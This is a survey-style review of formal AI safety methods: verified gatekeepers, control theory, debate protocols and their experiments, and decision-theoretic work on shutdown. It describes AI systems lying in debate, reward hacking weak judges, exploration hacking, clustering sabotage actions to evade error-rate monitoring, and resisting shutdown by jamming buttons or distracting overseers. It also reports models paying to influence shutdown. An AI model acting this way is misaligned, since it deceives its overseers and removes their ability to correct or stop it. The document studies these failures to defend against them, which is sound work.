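In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool that about a million programmers use, says that he likes formal verification but objects to the overclaiming. He says the three-part design leaves the problem unsolved and has "just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spend the time examining the threats directly, asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. He compares proving that DNA is safe for humans to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

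Replacing one problem with another can be progress if the new one is easier. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. Anyone who knows the rules can check that a grandmaster's move is legal without understanding why it is good. Similarly, engineers could check an AI system's plan for a power grid against the physics of the grid without examining how the system produced it. They could also reuse the model of the grid for the next AI system, so they would do most of the work only once.

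This also answers another of Hatfield-Dodds' objections, that model weights are far too complicated to reason about. The co-author largely agrees with him, and says that guaranteed safe AI doesn't try to prove anything about the weights of large models. But when an AI system's output is advice, its effects depend on how people react, and an accurate and readable model of human behaviour would be harder to build than the AI system it was meant to check. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence.

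Hatfield-Dodds had attended the workshop where the paper was drafted and been offered co-authorship. In a later exchange he complained that supporters cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but dangerous near-future AI to argue that it is important. This may be the most damaging criticism anyone has made. A grid controller proved to be safe would be well worth having, but it would do nothing about a general-purpose agent run by someone else.

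Supporters could answer that people should keep the most powerful systems contained and use them only for tasks with checkable results. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that this would last. He argues that conventional code won't match machine learning at what machine learning does best, and that once people have a safe tool, somebody will repeatedly ask it what to do next and feed the answers to a robot.

There was also a dispute about timing. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but not much with modelling until it was already superintelligent, which would be too late. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) begins with a forecast of human-level AI by 2027 and superhuman AI a year or two later, so it didn't assume there was much time either. Machine-checked proofs have since become easy to produce, as both sides expected. AI has also begun to help with specifications, at least for software,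 as in Google's proof about Signal. Nothing comparable seems to exist for viruses or for people's reactions to advice, so Dickson's doubts about modelling still stand.

### ARIA changes course

ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its director. It began in mid-2024 and will finish at the end of 2027. Some teams would build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs, others would train AI systems to use those tools, and others would apply the results in industry. The central idea was a gatekeeper, a verified system placed between a powerful AI system and the world. The reasoning was that if gatekeepers proved economically valuable, it would be easier to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind one.

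In November 2025, shortly before applications were due to close, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained AI systems. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He no longer saw much sense in paying a dedicated team to develop abilities that general models would soon have anyway, and he thought he would probably select nobody. When he told colleagues this, ARIA's technology chief suggested stopping immediately.

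The £18 million set aside for that work went into the tools, which would now cover ordinary software and hardware as well as machinery. Dalrymple's preferred first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He cited HACMS as proof that this could work. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

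By May 2026 Nora Ammann, the programme's former technical specialist, had become its director. *Safeguarded AI*, her rewritten statement of the programme's aims, gives two reasons for the change of course. AI had progressed faster than expected, which is why the £18 million was moved. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely to come in time, so the programme would work on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

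Neither reason concerns whether a gatekeeper would work. ARIA doesn't report that any team has built one for a complicated part of the world, or that any has tried and found it impossible, so critics can't use the change as evidence that the world is too hard to model. The hard modelling problems are still open, though, so supporters can't claim that politics was the only obstacle.

Better general models make the tools for the original plan more powerful, but they also leave less time before there are systems that need a gatekeeper. Political developments are bad for the plan, because a gatekeeper is useful only if the people running a dangerous AI system agree to put it behind one. Tegmark and Omohundro's version would also need every maker of powerful chips to take part. A verified firewall protects whoever installs it, even if nobody else does, so it makes sense for a programme that no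 longer expects an agreement.

A successful firewall won't settle the argument, however, because it would confirm something both critics already believe. Dickson wants engineers to keep verifying code, and Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, though he doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, where a certified system might combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup. If such a system ran part of a real grid for several years, that would be much stronger evidence, because the proof would have to hold up despite weather, worn-out equipment and human behaviour.

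The research on tools retains some of the original ambition. One aim is a mathematical language for describing systems that combine physics, software and chance, including uncertainties to which nobody can assign a probability. One might use that language to limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing, which means choosing a default against which to measure harm. The programme also funds work on how groups of people with different preferences could agree on acceptable risks, as the definition's first condition requires.

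Ammann also lists as an open question whether frontier models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030". The programme must keep revisiting this question because how much AI can help depends on how aligned and reliable it is. A proof assistant can check an AI system's proofs, but people have to review the world models and specifications that AI helps to write, and a deceptive system would have its best chance of misleading them there.

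### Control theory

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, recommends a different branch of mathematics, control theory, which engineers use to design autopilots and thermostats. Engineers describe how a system changes from one moment to the next, measure it, and calculate corrections. Perrier thinks alignment researchers rely too much on observations of particular models, which are hard to generalise. He divides an AI system and its setting into ten layers, from physical hardware to society. He wants researchers to say what they can measure and adjust at each layer, and how a correction at one layer affects the others.

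His worked example links training to behaviour. Let w be a model's weights, u the correction that training applies, and y a safety score such as the toxicity of the model's output. Then

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise,

y(t) = c·w(t) + noise,

where c records how much each weight adds to the score. The controller sees only y. It pays a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between y and a target, and further penalties for large weights and large corrections. Control theory supplies the best possible strategy, which is to estimate the weights from the noisy scores and then act as if the estimate were exact.

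A smaller version of the problem has one weight w, which the controller can observe, and a penalty of w² + u² at each step. The best rule is u ≈ 0.618w, so the controller removes about 62% of the deviation each time. Apart from the noise, the total penalty from a starting weight w is then about 1.62w², compared with 2w² if the controller removed the whole deviation at once.

These strategies are optimal for the equations, but the equations don't describe a language model. Its toxicity isn't a weighted sum of its weights, and nobody could write down c. The example also contains a small specification gap. Perrier gives "toxicity at or below a limit" as a possible goal, but squaring the distance from a target also penalizes scores below it. With a target of 0.1, a score of 0.05 gets the same penalty as a score of 0.15.

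Perrier anticipates the objection that frontier models are too large and strange for these methods. He replies that whole branches of control theory deal with uncertainty, and that rough models can still provide useful limits on risk. He answers the objection from Goodhart's law by saying that the law applies to every method that optimises something, and that robust control can prepare for the worst case. Robust control can do that only if someone first states how large the disturbances might be. Aircraft designers get that figure by measuring gusts, but it isn't clear what anyone would measure to get one for the ways a language model might learn to game a toxicity score.

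## Debate between AI systems as a way to check hard answers

Perrier's controller needs a safety score for every output, and for many tasks people can't supply an accurate one. If an AI system produces a 300-page proof or a huge software change, a reviewer may not be able to tell whether it is right. Training on the reviewer's verdicts would then reward work that merely looks right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a remedy based on complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems take to solve. Two AI systems argue about the answer, and a person only has to judge the argument.

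Both systems see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, says Alaska and the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice objects that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument that the debaters expect to be decisive, not everything that could be said about either place. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, training both systems to win should make them honest, and people could then use their answers without staging a debate each time.

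### A judge who checks one number

To prove a theorem about this game, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They showed that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge that always reaches the right answer if both debaters play optimally. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew how to turn any such problem into a game of manageable length, in which the answer is yes exactly when the first player can force a win. The debaters play that game, and the judge only has to score the final position.

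Suppose Alice claims to know the sum of 1,048,576 numbers, and Bob says her total is wrong. Alice must give a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two subtotals add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong too, and Bob picks that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. The disputed part shrinks to 524,288 numbers, then 262,144, and after 20 rounds to a single number, which the judge looks up in the list. The judge has done 20 additions and checked one number. If Alice's total was right and she keeps telling the truth, all her subtotals will be right and Bob can't win.

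Bob's success depends on choosing the correct half each time. If only one entry were wrong and he guessed, he would reach it with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. Here he can choose correctly because adding up a million numbers is easy for a computer. In Irving and colleagues' much harder example, the debaters dispute how many primes there are below 2ⁿ. For n = 200, the judge needs about 200 rounds and one test of whether a number is prime, but the best counting method the paper cites would take the debaters around 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or 10³⁰.

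The theorem permits this because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only", so the theorem's role is closest to providing a target, one of the four jobs a formal result can do.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Limits on computing power help a dishonest debater. For example, Alice might claim that a number is prime when it is the product of two very large primes. She argues that it has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. Bob has run a fast test showing that the number isn't prime, so he knows that at least one of these claims is false. But he can't tell which half to pick, because doing that round after round would factor the number, and no known method does that quickly. He has to guess, and the debate will almost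 certainly end at a small interval that really does contain no factor.

In the obfuscated arguments problem, an argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that the problem arose naturally in experiments Beth Barnes reported in 2020, in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument whose error an equally expert opponent couldn't locate. The honest debater can say that one of the steps must be wrong, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases, any step the judge checks will probably be correct.

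*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in advance. In the sum example, she would list all 1,048,576 running totals. Bob would work through them and point to the first wrong one, and the judge would check only that one addition. An honest debater now needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

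The 2023 protocol also allows for disagreement among people. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study as badly flawed and estimates that 75% of people would agree. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. The proof works only if the conclusion isn't too sensitive to such estimates. If people's probabilities all shift by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than Kδ. The number of human judgements is constant for a given K and grows with K². For K = 1, the published protocol would require roughly 20 million judgements of the disputed step, though a better analysis could presumably reduce this a great deal.

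A more serious limitation is that the complete argument has to exist in steps that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be far too long to write out, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. For a large program, it would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. Splitting a claim repeatedly, as in the sum example, avoids writing everything out but brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

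### Betting on probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and Bob states how likely each one is to be true, so he doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches something a person can judge.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob gives each a probability of 0.9. If Alice picks one and bets that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her average gain is

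0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0,

so the obfuscated argument earns her nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find probabilities good enough to keep a dishonest Alice's gains small, using a limited multiple of her computing power. That multiple includes a factor of 2³ᵠ in the proof, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. For two subclaims the factor is 64, but for ten it is about a billion, so the guarantee looks practical only if Alice splits her claims into very few parts.

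The protocol requires an honest Alice to be able to answer every subclaim that might come up and to make a stable argument. In a stable argument, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small number ρ. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies do so has ρ = 4, however many studies there are. An argument with ten steps that must all be correct has ρ = 10, because ten separate 1% risks can add up to 10%. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels of splitting. With three levels, this is 1/256 for ρ = 4 but only 1/10,000 for ρ = 10, which may be too weak a signal to train on. The protocol is therefore poorly suited to long proofs, in which one wrong step invalidates the proof.

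When an argument is unstable, Alice loses whether or not she is honest, because the protocol can't distinguish the two cases. This is a safe way to fail, since false arguments of this kind no longer win. But it solves only part of the original problem, because true arguments that look just like them also lose.

An early version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, which made the main result wrong. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error. A proof assistant such as Lean might have caught it sooner, and the 2023 paper's theorem about fallible human judgements does have a Lean proof.

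Researchers are also reconsidering whether the second system is necessary. Complexity theorists have long known that a single untrusted system can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem, but the proof fails if the judge has to consult a black box such as human opinion. Having two systems compete was one way to avoid this problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends efficient single-system proofs to some computations that consult such a box.

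### Experiments with people and models

The 2018 paper included a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Then two programs that could see the whole picture, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest program won against all nine possible lies for 88.9% of the pictures. Because the baseline used random pixels, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from having an opponent and how much from choosing pixels well.

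Researchers moved on to debates in words between 2022 and 2024, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe the mixed results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Short debates about reading-comprehension questions didn't make judges more accurate. Later studies compared debate with consultancy, the usual baseline, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

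Consultancy is a weak baseline for judging debate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Beating consultancy may therefore only mean that debate misleads people less than consultancy does.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a fairer baseline, in which the adviser defends its own answer. A judge model saw a programming or logic problem and a stronger model's solution, and had to say whether the solution was correct. Its score balanced two kinds of mistake, accepting wrong solutions and rejecting correct ones. Adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was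 better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections. Rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit, which fits poorly with a theory in which most of the benefit comes from the later rounds.

Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on scientific topics that few of them knew much about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, and about half of the judges started out with a false belief about the topic. People chose the correct statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. With a consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. This is good evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, though random guessing would have scored 50%. Weighted voting among several judges reached 65.3%. When models judged the debates, GPT-5.2 improved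 from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could also be due to chance.

The style of an argument can also sway judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had models argue about who committed the crime in a detective story, with one model accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches, for example by adding jargon, padding or fallacies. Across 369 human judges, this shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers used only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge and put off none, but they did not train a system against people to learn what persuades them. A system trained that way might shift verdicts much more.

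Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train the debaters in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, though with a weaker model as the judge. Their team at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve competition-style maths problems, and the judge decided whether each solution was right. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

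Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Refuting a lie was easier than lying only after the designers had adjusted the rules. Kenton and colleagues think this kind of exploitation of the judge is probably the default result of training with debate.

### What a safety case would still need

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, set out what a safety case based on debate would require. They imagine an AI agent that does research for an AI company in an offline data centre, which the developers reset after each run of about 12 hours. A developer would have to show that the agent had learned to debate well in training,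 that good debaters mostly give correct answers, that continued training would keep the agent honest during use, and that the setting could tolerate its remaining errors.

The theorems mainly support the second of these claims. They can also show that a pair of good debaters exists, but not that training has found it. Developers would see the rewards level off, but that could also happen because training got stuck. The model could cause this by never trying certain strong counterarguments, so that training never reinforced them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say that no one yet knows how to rule it out reliably. One idea is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If her reward then drops a lot, the two hadn't reached their best play. Another is to use the kind of heuristic explanations ARC is looking for, but these don't yet exist for large models.

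How well people judge debates is also an empirical question. Training should average out their random errors but not their systematic ones. Developers could compare people's verdicts with known answers in mathematics, though people who judge well there may do worse elsewhere. In prover-estimator debate, Alice can also use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim wouldn't notice. The sketch's diagram has a box for evidence that real research questions have stable arguments, but Buhl and colleagues left it blank.

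Tolerating errors is also hard. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in ten million. But an agent that concentrated its bad actions could make ten of them in one run out of every ten and still average 0.1%. The sketch therefore needs a reason to expect that errors won't cluster, and the resets provide only part of that reason.

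Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". The institute's Alignment Project funds outside research on alignment, including the complexity theory behind debate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally because researchers tend to write them to justify a system that already exists, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards.

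### Questions without an agreed answer

All of these theorems assume that each question has a correct answer, although human judgement may help to determine it. Such questions can go beyond mathematics. For example, a debate could establish that about 60% of people, after considering the arguments, would call some medical experiment wrong. The 2023 protocol is built to check claimed percentages of this kind. But the percentage is a fact about those people, and it wouldn't settle whether the experiment is wrong or whether 60% is enough to forbid it.

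One could define the right answer as whatever a chosen group of judges would conclude after hearing every possible argument. The mathematics would then apply, but different groups might reach different conclusions, and the theorem provides no basis for choosing between them. Inferring people's values from their behaviour also has limits. Buhl and colleagues avoid the issue by restricting their agent to technical questions and excluding value judgements.

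Irving and colleagues raised this worry in 2018, when they asked whether a debate could talk people out of mistaken moral views. They suggested testing whether longer debates reduce known biases, which would work where researchers agree on what counts as a bias. Liu and colleagues could tell that style had misled some of their judges because a detective story has a correct answer, the culprit. If the same rewriting shifted verdicts about euthanasia by 8.6 points, researchers would have no solution to compare the verdicts with, and people who disagreed about euthanasia would probably also disagree about whether the judges had been misled.

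## The shutdown problem in decision theory

Even the best method of checking an AI system's answers will miss some mistakes, and people may disagree about what counts as one. It would help a great deal if they could at least switch a system off when they didn't like what it was doing. A shutdown rule also looks easy to specify, because "stop when somebody presses the button" doesn't require a theory of harm or deception.

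Simple AI systems are easy to shut down. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, has no information that people can shut it down, and couldn't stop them if it did. Shutdown becomes harder when an agent has this information and can influence whether anyone presses its shutdown button, because most goals are easier to achieve if the agent keeps running. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch coffee if it has been switched off.

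Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, describes the task as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last requirement rules out agents that do nothing. The agent must not try to cause the press because an agent that wanted to be shut down might do something alarming to make people press the button. Corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down, also includes behavior such as repairing broken safety measures. Most of the mathematics concerns the button because it is the smallest version of the problem.

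### Compensating an agent for being shut down

*Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, is the best-known early attempt at the problem. Most of them worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit devoted to the theory of AI safety. In their model, an agent acts once, people either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function, N, for normal work and another, S, that rewards shutting down. The obvious plan is to have the agent maximise S if people press the button and N otherwise.

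Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 10 to normal work and 0 to shutting down, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 5. If it can jam the button by using up 1 unit of utility, its expected utility rises to 9, so it jams the button. Raising the utility of shutdown to 20 creates the opposite problem. Leaving the button alone then has an expected utility of 15, but using up the same 1 unit to make sure somebody presses it gives 19, so the agent does that.

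Utility indifference, a technique devised by Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, removes both incentives by adjusting the agent's utility after a press. If a is the agent's first action, the adjustment is

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a],

where E is the expected value given what follows the bar. Adding f(a) to S makes the agent's expected utility the same whether or not anyone presses the button, and equal to what normal work would have brought. In the example, leaving the button alone is now worth 10 and jamming it is worth 9. And once someone has pressed the button, f(a) can no longer change, so the agent does best by shutting down. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent would never pay anything to change the probability of a press.

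They also found serious flaws. Suppose the agent is writing software to control cranes on a building site. With a little extra effort, it could make the cranes stop safely when someone presses the button. The agent won't make that effort, however small it is and however much damage the cranes might do, because the adjustment makes up for the fall in S when the cranes can't stop. If someone pressed the button, the agent would shut down but the cranes would keep running.

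The other flaw is that the agent can gain by having the button pressed after bad luck. Suppose N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected value is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of N given no press is 10, and the adjustment gives the agent 10 after tails too. The agent therefore builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its button might instead commit to doing damage whenever it had bad luck, so that people would press the button.

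Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem. They were less hopeful about fixing the crane problem, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. They also had no exact definition of shutting down. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people by stopping at once, but a rule that let it tidy up first would give it a reason to keep running.

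They also didn't favor adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button. An agent that still had a reason to influence its programmers would look for ways to do so that the penalty didn't cover, so the penalty's definition would be another place for a specification gap.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to give the agent an incentive to keep its off switch working. Their robot aims to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

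Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a person who never errs, the person allows the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot leaves its switch alone because the person's decision contains information that the robot lacks.

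Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability q. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − q) − 0.4 × 10 × q = 6 − 10q,

which is more than 2 only if q is below 0.4. The table repeats the calculation for a more confident robot.

| | Action is good with probability 0.6 | Action is good with probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 9 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the person | 6 − 10q | 9.5 − 10q |
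| Deferring is best when | q is below 0.4 | q is below 0.05 |

In this example the robot defers only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is sensible in some cases, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But this rule also means the incentive to defer weakens as the robot becomes more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified.

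Their general result uses a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to defer is

Δ = σ²s − |μ|c.

Here c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and s measures how strongly the person's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value. If the person pressed the switch at random, s would be 0 and the robot would have no reason to wait for them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, proving that a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch if the person is only partly rational.

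Designers could make the robot very unsure of itself, but that would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too uncertain will ask so often that it becomes too inefficient to help.

Ryan Carey, another AI safety researcher, raised a more damaging objection soon afterwards. The argument for deferring assumes that the robot's beliefs are roughly right. Suppose a programming error makes the robot 95% sure that an action is good when such actions are good only 60% of the time, and that the person errs 10% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9 and deferring 8.5, so it bypasses the person. In fact, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5. People want an off switch largely in case the programmers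 have made a mistake, but this kind of mistake removes the robot's reason to let people use the switch.

Soares and colleagues had made a similar point with the example of an agent that has to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain about the details but never questions the assumption its programmers got wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the problem of wrong models to future work. They also noted that if the robot can learn what people want in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

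### Thornley's theorems

Thornley asked which properties of an agent lead it to interfere with its shutdown button. By the first of his three theorems, an agent that prefers the outcome in which its button stays unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers the opposite will try to cause a press. Most of the theorem's six conditions are mild. For instance, the agent must think at least one step ahead and favor higher odds of getting what it prefers. The most debatable condition is that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

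This theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference between running and stopping, but the second theorem shows how rarely an agent can lack that preference. Suppose an agent discovers facts for us in either a short run or a long run, and can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are the same length. If it is also indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2, it must prefer a long run with 3 facts to that short run, and that short run to a long run with 1. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, it can lack a preference in at most 6.

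The third theorem concerns what an agent will give up to prevent or cause its own shutdown. Let (5, 5) stand for discovering five facts today and five tomorrow, and suppose the agent is indifferent between this and discovering five today and then shutting down. If the agent is at all patient, it will sometimes give up a fact today for several tomorrow, so it might prefer (4, 8) to (5, 5). It must then also prefer (4, 8) to five facts and a shutdown, which suggests it would give up a fact today to keep running. The same reasoning with (6, 2) suggests it would sometimes give up a fact today to be shut down. More patient agents will give up more, and people generally want agents to be patient.

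Thornley uses the theorems as a checklist, since any agent that reliably leaves its shutdown button alone must violate at least one of their conditions. He doubts that developers could be sure they had succeeded with the obvious choice, training the agent to dislike tampering, because tampering is a complicated idea. For example, avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance, but doing excellent work doesn't.

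In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorems give little support to fears of catastrophe. He compares an AI agent to his dog, which likes to eat disgusting things but drops them when told to. An agent that cares at all about people's wishes may prefer to keep running only until someone asks it to stop. The request is also evidence that something has gone wrong, and an agent that takes this evidence seriously might well want to shut down. Such agents could violate human wishes in many small ways without ignoring an urgent warning.

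This is a fair point about the burden of proof. The theorems don't show that training will produce agents that meet their conditions, let alone agents that would ignore a warning about a catastrophe. But Thorstad's alternative relies on the agent caring about people and drawing the right conclusion from their request. That inference is the same one used in the off-switch game, so Carey's objection applies here too. Thornley wants something that would work even if training failed to make the agent care.

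### Preferences that ignore length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents that violate a condition called completeness. Roughly, an agent's preferences are complete if, whenever it has no preference between two options, slightly improving one makes the agent prefer it. People often violate this condition. For example, you might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when the mint comes with chocolate chips, even though you would always choose mint with chips over plain mint.

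A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, from its start until its shutdown. An agent that satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) has preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent that lacks a preference between two trajectories chooses between them at random.

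He proves that POST and some further conditions lead to neutrality, which means that the agent won't pay to change when it is shut down. Suppose an agent can collect 4 coins if its shutdown comes early and 10 if it comes late, and each is equally likely. By distracting its overseer, it could cut the chance of an early shutdown to 10%, at a cost of one coin in either case. An ordinary agent would compare the averages, which are

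0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 without the distraction,

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4 with it,

and would distract the overseer. A neutral agent compares 3 coins with 4 for an early shutdown and 9 with 10 for a late one. It does worse by distracting the overseer in both comparisons, so it gets on with its work. This would hold even if the agent cared only about making paperclips. Thornley therefore sees POST as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to make an agent do what people want or dislike resisting shutdown.

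A standard objection to incomplete preferences is that others can exploit them. Someone with mint chip ice cream might swap it for pistachio, then swap the pistachio for plain mint, and end up worse off than at the start. Thornley answers that an agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but for his purposes it only has to be possible.

### Training agents to be neutral

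The training method, DReST, rewards an agent less for choosing a length it has already chosen often. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it can't alternate between lengths, so its best strategy is to choose at random. Its reward also depends on how close it comes to the best possible result for the length it chose. Thornley and colleagues first tested DReST in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, using simple agents that moved around small grids.

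Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then tried the method on neural networks. On the grids, agents collected coins and could press a button that delayed their shutdown. An agent's neutrality score was 0 if it always chose the same length and 1 if it chose both equally often. On grids they hadn't seen before, agents trained with two different algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77, about what an agent would get by choosing one length 79% of the time. Their share of the coins available for their chosen length was also 11% and 18% larger than that of ordinary agents. The researchers hadn't expected this, and suspect that the randomness kept the agents from learning the training grids too closely.

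The researchers also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 written problems. Each problem offered a good and a bad short run and a good and a bad long run. Before training, Qwen gave long runs a probability of 99.5% and Llama gave them 78.9%. After training, both gave long runs a probability very close to 50% on new kinds of problem, and they almost never chose the bad runs.

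A harder test had 500 problems of a type not used in training. As in the overseer example, the model could make a later shutdown more likely. Doing so raised its average score but lowered its score for any given shutdown time.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Share of problems where this was the likeliest choice | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

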